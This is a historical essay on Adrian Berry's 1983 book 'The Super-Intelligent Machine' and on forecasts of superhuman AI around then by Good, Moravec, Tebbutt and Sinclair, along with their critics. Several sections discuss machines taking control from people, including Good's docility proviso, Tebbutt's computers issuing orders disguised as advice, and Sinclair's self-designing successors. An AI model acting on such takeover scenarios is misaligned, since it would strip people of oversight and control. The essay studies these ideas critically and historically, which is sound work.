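# Adrian Berry's "The Super-Intelligent Machine" (1983): argument and reception

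## Adrian Berry and the idea of a superhuman machine before 1983

*The Super-Intelligent Machine: An Electronic Odyssey* is a non-fiction book by the British science journalist Adrian Berry (1937–2016), which Jonathan Cape published in London in 1983. A super-intelligent machine, in the ordinary sense, is one cleverer than any human. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, had already argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Over the next three decades, other writers developed Turing's remark into an argument, predicted when it would come true and presented the idea to general readers.

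### Berry as a science writer

Berry was science correspondent of The Daily Telegraph from 1977 to 1996 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Berry, Adrian* (2022), an enthusiastic advocate of space flight. His best-known early book, *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974), was a bestseller about the human future in the universe. *The Iron Sun* (1977) drew on physicists' speculation at the time that travellers might use black holes as short cuts between the stars. The encyclopedia describes that book as "lively if not altogether rigorous". Berry also wrote fiction, beginning with *Koyama's Diamond* (1982), a novel of intrigue in a far-future planetary system.

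Berry wrote for newspaper readers and disliked jargon. In Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, a younger science writer remembers using the word "chirality" over dinner. Berry asked what it meant, was told "handedness", and suggested using that word instead.

Machine intelligence seems to have been a new subject for Berry in 1983. The SF Encyclopedia describes his earlier non-fiction as mostly about physics and speculative technology and does not mention thinking machines, though his survey of the next ten thousand years could easily have touched on them in passing. It also does not identify where he found the idea, which a journalist covering his subjects could have come across in several places.

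### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The fullest statement of the idea came from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He then joined the Manchester team that built the first stored-program electronic computer in 1948, as Husbands recounts in *Machine Intelligence*, a short history of the field in Britain. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) made the argument in a few sentences, which can be broken into the following steps.

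1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

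The first two steps are hard to dispute because they follow from the definition. If a machine beats every human at every intellectual task, and design is such a task, then it beats every human at design. The argument depends mostly on the third step, from "better machines" to an "explosion". A better machine in each generation is not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, the next adds a half, the one after adds a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a superior successor, yet none ever reaches a capability of 2. An explosion requires that the gains do not shrink in this way and that the generations do not take ever longer to build. Good treated the matter as obvious and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

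The argument also takes for granted that somebody can build the first machine. On this point Good was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomic, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The doubling was a guess. The design he had in mind was a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does.

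The proviso about docility affects whether people would be glad of the explosion, not whether it happens. Its phrasing is odd because the machine itself supplies the method of control, so its owners would have to trust its advice before they had any independent means of restraining it. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, later complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea, since such a machine would not be humankind's "tool".

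That is a little unfair to Good, who did see the danger. He began the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested later in the paper that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers.

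Good's predicted dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, changed considerably. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned then that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would only require spending many times more, and a baby Newton would add a small percentage to that. By 1965 he would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. In 1970 he settled on 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 prediction. The 1978 date had passed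 five years before Berry's book came out.

### Dating the machine from evolution and from hardware

Good never showed how he arrived at the years he predicted. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University, tried to calculate one. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) separated the question of when computers would be powerful enough to match a brain from the question of how hard it would then be to program them.

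For the second part he turned to evolution. He reckoned that about 300 million years passed between the first neuron and the worm, a similar period between worms and simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years between those vertebrates and human beings. Engineers had electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, as Moravec saw it, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. On this comparison, thirty years of engineering matched 300 million years of natural selection, and another thirty years would bring truly smart machines by 2010.

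Moravec supported this by arguing that intelligence arises easily. The ancestors of humans and octopuses diverged about a billion years ago, when the most complicated animals had little more than a nerve net, yet both lines produced clever animals. Crows, whales and elephants evolved intelligence by other routes. Moravec reasoned that if intelligence had evolved several times, it could not depend on wildly improbable leaps.

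The second of these arguments is better than the first. Independent origins are real evidence that moderate intelligence is not a fluke. They are much weaker evidence about the last stretch, from an octopus opening a food container to a person designing a computer, because only one lineage has covered it. The timetable has very little support, because Moravec chose which inventions to pair with which animals, and other choices would have produced another date. The comparison also doesn't explain why the step from a semi-intelligent machine to an intelligent one should take engineers exactly as long as the step before it.

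Moravec made two estimates of the hardware gap between a brain and a PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers then used. In the first, he reckoned that the visual cortex did the equivalent of 10,000 simple retinal operations a second, while a program needed about two minutes for one. He converted these rates to 3 million operations an hour for the brain and 30 for the computer, which made the brain 100,000 times faster at vision. Since the visual cortex is roughly a tenth of the brain, the gap for the whole brain came to a factor of a million. But he converted the brain's rate incorrectly. Ten thousand operations a second is 36 million an hour, which makes the gap about 1.2 million for vision and 12 million for the whole brain.

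The second estimate used a general measure that Moravec called compute power:

compute power = log₂ N / t

Here N is the number of equally likely states that a device can move to next, and t is the time the move takes. Moravec estimated that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The figure for the PDP-10 was about ten million. The ratio is four million, which he rounded to "about a million". The measure counts the states the hardware can reach, whether or not any of them amount to thinking, so it is at best a rough guide to size.

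The cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. In 1978 ten million dollars bought a scientific computer more than a hundred times as powerful as a PDP-10, and 10,000 of these, for $100 billion, would in principle equal a brain. Twenty more years of falling prices would cut this cost by a factor of 10,000, so a single ten-million-dollar machine would be powerful enough by the start of the twenty-first century. Correcting the error in the vision estimate delays this by only about five years, because with exponential growth even a large error in the starting point changes the date only slightly. Falling prices do not answer the harder question of what program to run.

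From there Moravec reached much the same conclusion as Good. Cheap machines would program and engineer their own successors, and he saw no reason why progress should stop at the human level. He wrote of "super-intelligent mechanisms" that would apply their discoveries to making themselves smarter still. He did not think people could simply decline the technology, since a society that stopped developing it would lose out to rivals that continued. As a way out, he suggested that humans join the machines. A robot surgeon would replace the brain with a computer simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake.

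Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence were rare in the years around Berry's book. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three published individual predictions from 1971 to 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three extrapolate from computer power. Muehlhauser warns that the collection may be heavily biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. The true number was probably higher, but the drop from the 1960s is still large.

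### The idea reaches general readers

Before 1983, most people who came across the idea of an ultraintelligent machine did so outside technical papers. The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described it in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in December 1968. He followed I. J. Good closely and quoted him by name. Clarke wrote that once machines became truly intelligent, there would be a kind of chain reaction, with computer generations lasting perhaps only a few months. He quoted Good's line that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but left out the condition that it be docile. He focused on the word "need", asking what people would do when they no longer needed to do anything.

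Clarke's answer was mostly cheerful. He thought society would have to organise itself around full unemployment, with boredom replacing war and hunger as the main problem and education as the cure. A much smaller human population would live among restored wilderness, while the machines operated separately in the deep sea or in orbit. He compared the arrangement to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society whose values they have largely rejected. Clarke did not explain what would keep the peace between the two cultures. He joked in the same essay that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150, but he saw no reason why the arrangement should not last for many centuries.

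Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, brought the idea to a mass audience in Britain. He published *The Mighty Micro* in 1979, and ITV broadcast a six-part series based on it that autumn, just after his death at the age of 48. The book's main theme was the microprocessor, a complete computing circuit on a silicon chip. Its central comparison, as Jack Shafer explained in *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, his review of the American edition for Reason, was with the steam engine. Evans argued that the microprocessor would amplify the brain as the steam engine had amplified muscle, and would change society as radically. The Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)* lists some of his predictions for 2001, including a whole library in the space of one book, a twenty-hour working week and retirement at fifty.

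Evans also predicted ultra-intelligent machines with powers far greater than our own, according to *The Mighty Micro* (2017), a blog post by a reader who was a psychology student when Evans's book came out and who took up computing partly because of it. These machines were to come "eventually", after self-driving cars and robot lawnmowers. Neither Shafer nor the museum mentions them. Many of Evans's readers probably came away thinking about their jobs rather than about machines succeeding humans.

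### What computers could do around 1982

By then the microprocessor was in British homes. In January 1982 the BBC began *The Computer Programme*, a television series that introduced viewers to computing on the BBC Micro, which Acorn Computers had developed for the purpose. People used these small machines to learn programming and play games, and did not think of them as intelligent.

Chess gave a better idea of what the most advanced programs could do. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in August 1978, but a program from Northwestern University beat him in one game and drew another. Moravec attributed much of its success to its computer, which executed 14 million instructions a second, about ten times as many as earlier chess machines. Results in other fields were more uneven. A program called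 MACSYMA could manipulate algebra and calculus well enough for working scientists to rely on it. Other programs could identify spoken commands from a vocabulary of about a hundred words, or check whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Computers were worst at seeing, hearing and common sense, which people find effortless.

The money was going into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field. The first commercial success, R1, configured customers' orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Such a program can outperform a clerk at a single task, but it lacks the generality in Good's definition. It cannot design a better version of itself, so the argument for an explosion does not apply to it.

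In 1981 Japan announced the fifth-generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In Britain the Alvey report led the government to restore funding for AI research, which it had cut sharply after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in 1973. There was considerable excitement about AI, and some of it sounded like Good's. But after reviewing histories of the period and its press coverage, Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow programs, not machines with general human abilities.

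Many of the researchers were wary of it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 Fortune article that opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher, told the magazine that he feared a fad, with "romantic expectations" followed by great disappointment, as had happened before. The article estimated that it would take many more years of work before computer thought rose above "the idiot level".

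## What the book claimed, and what others forecast in 1983 and 1984

Jonathan Cape published *The Super-Intelligent Machine* in London in 1983, having already published two of Berry's books about space. Library catalogues give only the year, but Books.org, a book-listing site, gives the date as 10 March. The book is illustrated, and its subtitle, *An Electronic Odyssey*, seems to echo the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It has 182 numbered pages, with at most 166 of main text before the bibliography begins on page 167. The bibliography fills five pages, a fair amount for a popular book of this length, and is the obvious place to look for where Berry found the idea of a superhuman machine.

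Librarians classified it as a book about computers. It has two Dewey numbers, one for computing in general and one then used for artificial intelligence. Its Library of Congress number, QA76, is for computer science, whereas Elaine Rich's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, is in Q335, the class for AI. Berry may therefore have spent much of the book on ordinary computers, though a book's classification is weak evidence of what its author argued.

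The Internet Archive holds a scan of the book (identifier superintelligent00berr). The catalogue entries have no summary and the SF Encyclopedia lists the title without comment, so they do not show how Berry thought machines would overtake people, when he expected it or whether it worried him.

### Other writers on the subject

Berry was early by the standards of the popular computer press. In late 1984, Gilbert wrote in *The fifth generation*, an article for the magazine Sinclair User, that AI had made headlines in computer magazines and books only in the previous six months or so. He blamed the delay on the difficulty of writing about a subject with no simple vocabulary. Specialists had been publishing on AI for much longer. A list of AI books on the website oook.info has at least seven other titles from 1983, most for students and researchers.

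Two shorter pieces from these years contained explicit forecasts that machines would surpass people. David Tebbutt (1983), a British computer journalist, predicted in *Mere Human Playthings*, a June column for the trade paper MicroScope, that computers would replace humans as the dominant species on the planet. Clive Sinclair (1984), whose company made the cheap home computers that many British families owned, published *Predictions on our computerized future* in the American magazine Creative Computing that November. He expected silicon machines to rival their makers and then surpass them.

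Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and later led AI research at Edinburgh, wrote *The Creative Computer: Machine Intelligence and Human Knowledge* (1984) with Rory Johnston. Viking published it in London that October. It had 256 pages and cost £12.95, according to the heading of a review published by the Mathematical Association, *The creative computer, by Donald Michie and Rory Johnston* (1986). William Morrow published the book in the United States as *The Knowledge Machine: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Man* (Michie and Johnston, 1985). Its Dewey number is the one for social change caused by technology. These entries do not give the book's argument either, and the titles are a poor guide to it, because a computer can be creative in one field, for instance by finding a new rule for diagnosing a disease, without being cleverer than people in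 general.

### How machines would overtake people

Tebbutt began by noting that the brain sends signals at 120 metres a second, which is slow compared with signals inside a computer. An electrical signal in a cable travels at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, more than a million times faster. This difference is a reason to expect that a thinking machine would think quickly, but not that anyone can build one.

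For that, Tebbutt looked to the way the brain is organised. He described the mind as a collection of processors working in parallel, with copies of its memories in many places, and he saw no reason why computers should not work in the same way. Good had proposed something similar in 1965 with his very large neural network. Tebbutt added that computers could already make and answer telephone calls by themselves, so the international telephone system and all the machines attached to it could in effect form one vast computer. In 1983, however, an ordinary modem, the device that connected a computer to the telephone, carried only 300 to 1,200 bits a second. Computers joined in this way could pass each other messages, but the connection was too slow for them to work closely together on one problem as the parts of a brain do.

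Tebbutt's most important step concerns software. Programmers would write building blocks, small pieces of program that they knew worked, and the computer would decide how to combine them to solve different problems. One of those problems might be how to write better programs and building blocks, and Tebbutt thought that once computers were working on that, there would be "no stopping them". This is Good's intelligence explosion with better programs rather than better machines at each step, so it could happen on existing hardware.

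Tebbutt's version leaves the gap in Good's argument open, since each round of improvement might be smaller than the last. It also requires the computer to detect when it has made an improvement. A computer can easily test a new version of a program that sorts names by timing it against the old one. Testing a program that advises a government is much harder, because people disagree about what good advice is and may have to wait years to find out whether they got it. A machine that improved itself this way would probably advance fastest at tasks with a clear score, but Tebbutt's argument requires it to improve at everything.

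Sinclair started from hardware. He had been told that the human brain contains 10 billion cells, each with perhaps a thousand connections, or 10 trillion connections in all. Numbers of this size had once led people to dismiss the idea of a machine with human abilities, but Sinclair thought the pace of electronics had made that unsafe. He expected engineers to build a machine as complex as the brain first, then make it intelligent by loading the right software or changing its architecture (how its parts fit together). Once such machines surpassed people, they would be able to design themselves.

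Sinclair's conclusion depends mostly on the second of these steps, but he gave no argument for it. He said only that it would happen, though it might take a long time. A warehouse full of disconnected chips could have as many parts as a brain, so complexity alone is not enough. Moravec had separated the same two questions in 1978 and had at least offered evidence on the harder one, citing the number of times intelligence had evolved in animals.

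Sinclair also claimed that the machines would be alive. As a boy he had read science fiction about silicon-based creatures, and he now expected the electronics industry to produce them. By his dates, nature had taken about four billion years to get from the first bacteria to mankind, while electronics would need a century or less. Geoff Simons had defended a similar idea the year before in *Are Computers Alive?*. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1983) enjoyed the examples, which included unbeatable draughts programs and a machine that got a boy in shock talking again by bombarding him with conversation, but objected that Simons could credit machines with life, emotions and consciousness only because he had defined all three so narrowly.

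The same objection applies to Sinclair. He called the machines reproductive because they would design their own successors, but building those successors also requires mining materials, running a chip factory and supplying power. As long as people do those jobs, the machines cannot reproduce without human help. The forecast doesn't depend on calling the machines reproductive, though, because a machine could surpass people at every intellectual task whether or not biologists would consider it alive.

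Sinclair mentioned self-design mainly to show that silicon would end carbon's monopoly on life. He did not suggest that progress would speed up afterwards, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

### The dates

Tebbutt's column gave no date for the takeover and no way to work one out. He wrote that people were "on the verge" of creating a new threat to humanity, which suggests he thought it was close.

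Sinclair expected a machine as complex as the brain in 10 or 20 years, between 1994 and 2004. He showed no calculation, but a rough one can start by assuming that each of his 10 trillion connections needs one bit of memory, which is surely too little. The largest memory chips on sale in 1984 held about 260,000 bits, so the machine would have needed nearly 40 million of them. If the price of memory fell tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec gave for computing in general, the same amount of memory would cost as much as 400,000 of those chips at 1984 prices after ten years, and 4,000 after twenty. Sinclair's later date is therefore reasonable for a large and expensive machine, but his earlier date is optimistic.

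Sinclair's estimate of 10 billion brain cells was a quarter of Moravec's 40 billion. At the same rate of progress, using the higher figure would make Sinclair's forecast date only about three years later. Moravec also forecast the start of the twenty-first century, but their agreement is not strong confirmation, because both men assumed that electronics would keep improving at its recent pace, and a slowdown would have made both forecasts wrong.

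Sinclair was vaguer but more confident about the more important date, when machines would rival and then surpass people. He thought it "certain" that this would happen in "decades, not centuries". It is hard to see why he was certain, since by his own account the machine would still need the right software or architecture after the hardware was ready, and he did not know how long that would take. His forecast would still be correct if the hardware arrived in 2004 and the rest took another fifty years.

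Sinclair's nearer-term predictions are easier to check, and their record is mixed. He expected manufacturing to provide less than 10 per cent of employment in Britain by the end of the 1980s, but in 1990 the share was still well above that. He was much more accurate about telephones. When cellular networks were just starting in some American cities, he saw that smaller and more numerous cells would eventually let everyone carry a telephone, with a number that belonged to the person rather than a place. He understood how cellular networks worked and could say what engineers had to do next, whereas he had no such knowledge of how to make a machine intelligent.

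### What the machines would do

Most of Sinclair's article is about the years before machines surpass people. He said electronics would replace the mind as steam had replaced muscle, a comparison Christopher Evans had popularized in 1979. In factories, he expected robots that could see and feel to take over decisions from supervisors. Elsewhere, he argued, employers use people's minds mainly to store knowledge and to make decisions. Expert systems were already beginning to take over the first task, and he expected the fifth-generation computers then under development to share the second.

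He made a good economic point about expert systems. Moving a mining expert's knowledge into a computer is slow and difficult, but it has to be done only once. After that, anybody can copy the program, and a scarce skill becomes plentiful. This holds even if the program never becomes better than the expert, so expert systems could affect employment before any machine is superhuman.

Sinclair imagined a medical machine in every home, which would save people trips to the doctor and monitor their health far more closely than was then affordable. Each child would have an endlessly patient tutor. Robots would look after the elderly and perhaps keep them company. He suspected that a machine to teach mathematics or Latin would be easier to build than one to play tennis, because tennis requires very fast prediction and precise movement. Moravec had noticed the same pattern in the programs of the 1970s,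 which could do calculus but could barely see. Sinclair still expected machines to control movement well enough to drive cars, at over 200 miles an hour on main roads.

Further ahead, robots would farm deserts, mine the ocean beds and help to build an artificial world in space for thousands or millions of people. Colonising the galaxy might follow. Berry had been writing about that kind of future since 1974, but Sinclair came to the subject from the computer industry and saw intelligent machines as the way to pay for it.

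Tebbutt was more interested in decisions than in jobs. People already trusted computers with linear programming, a mathematical method of finding the best use of limited resources, such as the cheapest mixture of ingredients that meets a recipe. The sums are very tedious by hand, so people tended to act on whatever the computer worked out. Politicians used computer models too. Tebbutt expected people to hand over more and more of their choices to computers as life became too complicated for human brains to deal with in time.

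### Danger and control

He expected this habit of trust to extend to war. Each country's supercomputers would fight out their differences electronically and give their human "handmaidens" recommendations that were really orders. Tebbutt asked readers what they would do if a computer told them that a third world war would start unless somebody assassinated a certain person or blew up a certain building.

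The war example is more persuasive than the rest of the column because it assumes less. The computer only has to be right often enough that people rely on it, and to give advice that nobody can check before the deadline. It doesn't have to be cleverer than people at everything. Tebbutt wrote of machines playing "vast power games" but never explained why they would care about power. In the war example they don't have to care about it, because they are pursuing their owners' quarrels.

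It also suggests remedies that Tebbutt did not consider. A government could refuse to act on advice that came without reasons, or could put the same question to several systems built by different teams. Neither would help much against a machine clever enough to invent convincing reasons, but both might help with the more ordinary computers in his example. Tebbutt offered "no solutions". He compared computer engineers to the scientists who built the atomic bomb, absorbed in a technical challenge and unaware of where it led. He began the column by blaming people for letting the takeover happen, which implies that they could prevent it, but by the end he thought that it would probably happen whatever they did.

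Sinclair agreed that nobody would stop it, though he thought it could be stopped in principle. He wrote that the lid of Pandora's box was starting to open, but he was cheerful about most of what would come out. He argued that new technology often seems to bring misery because the disruption arrives before the benefits, and that this time the benefits would far outweigh the trauma. He was not much troubled by his own proposal to fit less dangerous criminals with tracking devices, and he answered fears of an Orwellian society by saying that offenders could choose prison instead. His answer deals with the offender's consent, but not with what else a government might do with a network that can follow people everywhere.

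Sinclair's model for a world without jobs was Athens under Pericles, where free citizens had slaves to serve and teach them and filled their time with art and learning. In the future, machines would replace the slaves. But earlier in the same article he had predicted that the machines would surpass people and design their own successors, and he never explained why such machines would go on serving. Good had at least made docility a condition of his forecast, and Moravec had suggested that people join the machines. Sinclair discussed whether anyone could halt the development of superhuman machines, but not how people might control them once they existed.

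## Reviews, objections and later readers

Web searches found no review of *The Super-Intelligent Machine* in New Scientist, The Spectator or the newspapers of New Zealand and Australia. Reviews may exist in the British national papers, Nature, the computer magazines or the science fiction press, so this is not evidence that critics ignored the book. Critics reviewed similar books and argued at length with other authors who expected machines to think, but not with Berry, though he answered a sceptic in a 1988 letter to The Spectator.

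### How reviewers received similar books

The Kirkus Reviews reviewer objected to the narrow definitions in Geoff Simons's *Are Computers Alive?* but found him persuasive, if "too clever by half". The reviewer preferred his survey of existing machines to his prediction that fifth-generation computers would surpass their designers. In *Computers coming alive?*, a review for New Zealand's The Press in March 1984, Birss allowed that computers might meet some of Simons's criteria for life. He did not accept that they could reproduce, since robots building robots in an automated factory seemed to him different from animals having young.

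David Ritchie's *The Binary Brain* got a worse review from Kirkus, which called it a jumble because Ritchie tended to agree with everyone he interviewed and yet favoured creating a "supermind". (The Kirkus website dates this notice January 1983, which must be wrong because the notice mentions the August review of Simons. A library catalogue that also lists *The Super-Intelligent Machine* dates Ritchie's book 1984.) Again, the reviewer preferred the laboratory reporting to the ideas. A reviewer could easily have praised Berry's journalism and passed over his forecast in the same way.

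### Macphee and the Chinese Room

In August 1984 the magazine Sinclair User printed *Silicon Dreams*, the speech in which Sinclair had presented his forecast to the US Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future. Some readers disliked it, and Bredbury objected in a letter to the magazine, *The mad Sir Clive?*, that human consciousness is not physical and that no software could ever copy it. Even if that is true, it would not rule out an ultraintelligent machine as Good defined it, because his definition concerns only what the machine can do. To rule one out, Bredbury would also have had to name an intellectual task that nobody can perform without being conscious.

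Alexander Macphee, a systems analyst, made a much fuller case that November in *Silicon nightmares*, which appeared in the same issue as Gilbert's article on the fifth generation. He began with the habit of comparing the brain to the latest machine. People had once described it as a Victorian office whose compartments sent each other memos, then as a telephone exchange, and now as a computer. Macphee thought the computer comparison was more seductive than the earlier ones but no better founded. It had made Sinclair's step from complex hardware to intelligence look easy.

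Macphee argued against this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with a Chinese text and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in lists of Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to put together other lists and pass them out. He understands none of the Chinese, and doesn't know that the text is a story, the lists coming in are questions about it, and the lists going out are good answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same kind of thing, so the program alone cannot give it understanding.

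The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system of man, rules and text understands it even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work in his head, so that nothing was left outside him, and he still wouldn't understand the story. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two systems, one of which understands Chinese, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

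A forecast of superhuman machines may not require the machines to understand anything. Searle's Chinese Room argument assumes that the room's answers are good. If a machine could design better computers by following rules in the same way, its successors would still be better computers, whether or not it understood electronics. Searle's argument is therefore a serious objection to calling such a machine a mind, but a weak objection to the claim that it could outperform people.

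Macphee's complaint about narrowness is more damaging. He wrote that expert systems worked because their designers strictly defined both the problems and the conditions in which the programs operated, and that chess programs succeeded in a world made entirely of rules. The evidence available in 1984 supported him. It showed that programs still had far to go, but he gave no reason why they could never cope with looser conditions.

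He also noticed a moral problem. Sinclair had offered superintelligent beings as menial slaves, but if they really were alive and intelligent, they would presumably have rights. And if machines did nearly all the work, who would buy the goods they made, and with what money?

Sinclair responded in an interview with Scolding in *Metal Clive* in February 1985. He called Macphee's article silly and outrageous, said it had misquoted or misinterpreted him, and attributed the disagreement about Athens to optimism and pessimism. But he also softened his earlier claim. The year before, he had been certain that machines would rival and surpass people. Now he said he knew that engineers could match the brain's complexity but did not know that they could make the machine do what a human does, though he thought it "very likely". This position is more defensible and close to what Macphee had been asking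 for.

He was as hopeful as ever about the machines' character. He said they would be "without guile" and that both Russians and Americans would be able to trust them. He gave Scolding no reason to think so, and he did not discuss the machines' rights. He predicted about five bitter years for jobs, after which employment would "cease to be a worry of the 90s". British unemployment fell in the late 1980s but was back above 10 per cent in 1993. Three decades after the speech, when Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, a reporter for BBC's *Syntax era* asked Sinclair about it and found him "pretty laid back".

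### Weizenbaum on thought and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a program that conversed with users about their state of mind. Theo Wood recounted in the same issue of Sinclair User that Weizenbaum was horrified that psychiatric specialists considered using such programs in place of human therapists. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), first published in Britain in 1984, Weizenbaum attacked the belief that formal rules can capture all human thought. He scorned John McCarthy, then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, who had said that only the lack of a powerful enough logical calculus had prevented such a formal account.

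Weizenbaum also reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books in October 1983, so his book and the review represent a single critic's opinion. In *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to match Japan's computer project. They wrote that machines would take over from people the burden of producing the world's future knowledge.

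Weizenbaum denied that computers produce even information. A computer that adds 2 and 5 gets 7, but nobody can tell from the 7 which numbers went in, or that they were added. The machine has transformed information and lost some of it. This point about information is correct, but it applies equally to people. Someone who finds the two prime factors of a large number has added no information in this sense either, because the number already determined its factors, yet that person now knows something they did not know before. If the factors count as new knowledge when a mathematician finds them, it is hard to see why they should not when a machine does.

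Weizenbaum's deeper argument, in The New York Review of Books, was that people cannot put much of what they know into words. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers follow, used to tell people who asked whether computers could think that if they described precisely what they wanted, somebody could program it. Believers in unlimited AI therefore have to hold that everything people do can be described precisely, which Weizenbaum said he did not believe.

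He may well have been right about that, but a program can learn a skill from examples even if its programmer can't describe it. Few people can say how they recognise a friend's face. In the spring of 1988 Myles Harris, writing for The Spectator (1988), sat in front of a device at Brunel University called WISARD. It took 15 seconds to scan his face and could then tell it from his host's, even when he pulled faces. It could distinguish up to 16 people. That is a long way from human judgement, but WISARD learned to do it without anyone describing the faces to it.

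The field's record also supported Weizenbaum. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems that people do. Twenty-five years later Weizenbaum called that ambition as absurd as ever. The failed forecast was a good reason to distrust the next date from the same people, but a weak reason to call the goal absurd, since a goal can be possible and still take far longer than its enthusiasts expect.

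Much of the review dealt with whether people should want such machines. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described a robot companion for the old that never tires of their stories. Weizenbaum thought the robot's attentions were a systematic lie, and asked why anyone would replace face-to-face dealings with patients, pupils or parents instead of finding out why those dealings had gone wrong. In an exchange of letters that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied that the robot was an obvious "sendup". Among the jokes, they made the good point that writing has also made a great deal of wickedness possible, and few people would give it up. Weizenbaum answered that engineers could and would build the robot whether or not it was a joke, so on this subject he credited the technology with more than its promoters did.

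Other reviewers were milder. *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984), in The Press, judged *The Fifth Generation* a polemic that achieved its aim, though with too little technical explanation for some readers. Gilbert enjoyed the book, but thought its idea of intelligence amounted to storing and retrieving huge amounts of data. Some people who worried about AI did not doubt that it would work. *How Wise Is AI Research?*, a computer column from about the same time, compared AI with atomic energy and biotechnology as something people could easily lose control of, and doubted that any power on earth could stop it.

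### Berry's defence of thinking machines

Berry himself joined the argument five years after his book. Harris's article in The Spectator had described visits to several British laboratories. At the Turing Institute in Glasgow, a researcher named Mowforth told him that a machine that can learn is intelligent, and that machines learn by rule induction, or working out general rules from examples. A computer shown enough patterns from a Rubik's cube, for instance, should find the rules for solving one. Harris concluded that the speed of AI's advance continually surprised even its most optimistic prophets.

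Matthew Huntbach, who was about to submit a doctoral thesis on rule induction at Imperial College London, called the article "a load of cobblers". Huntbach (1988) argued in *Mind my bytes* that if a statistician uses a computer to find that cancer patients share some common factor, the statistician has made the discovery and the computer is a tool. He wrote that a recent prize-winning dissertation on machines that learn how to do things had ended with a system that learned, after much prompting, to sort a list of numbers. He said his own system was better, "but not by a lot". He added that the AI books of the 1960s, which confidently predicted thinking robots within a couple of decades, were now embarrassing to read.

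Berry replied a week later in *Cobbling up thought* (1988), telling Huntbach that he was unlikely to become a successful computer scientist with that attitude. He wrote that machines had "progressed mightily" since a draughts program began beating its creator, Arthur Samuel of IBM. A computer had since defeated the world backgammon champion, he noted, and chess programs routinely beat everyone below grandmaster. Berry argued that good chess requires genuine thinking, because programmers give the machine only the rules and the objectives, and it works out for itself how to win. He quoted Hans Berliner, who wrote the backgammon program, as saying that a machine that mastered chess could soon be adapted to manage much of human affairs.

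Berry's letter is spirited but careless. Huntbach had written that "machine learning" had hardly progressed, but Berry quoted him as saying this of "machines", which is a much sillier claim. The chess programs of 1988 did not help Berry's case, because their programmers supplied not only the rules but also the search procedure and most of the formula for judging which side stood better. Samuel's program did learn, by adjusting how it scored positions as it played, but it was already decades old, which rather supports Huntbach. The backgammon victory came in one short match in 1979, in which the program had lucky dice.

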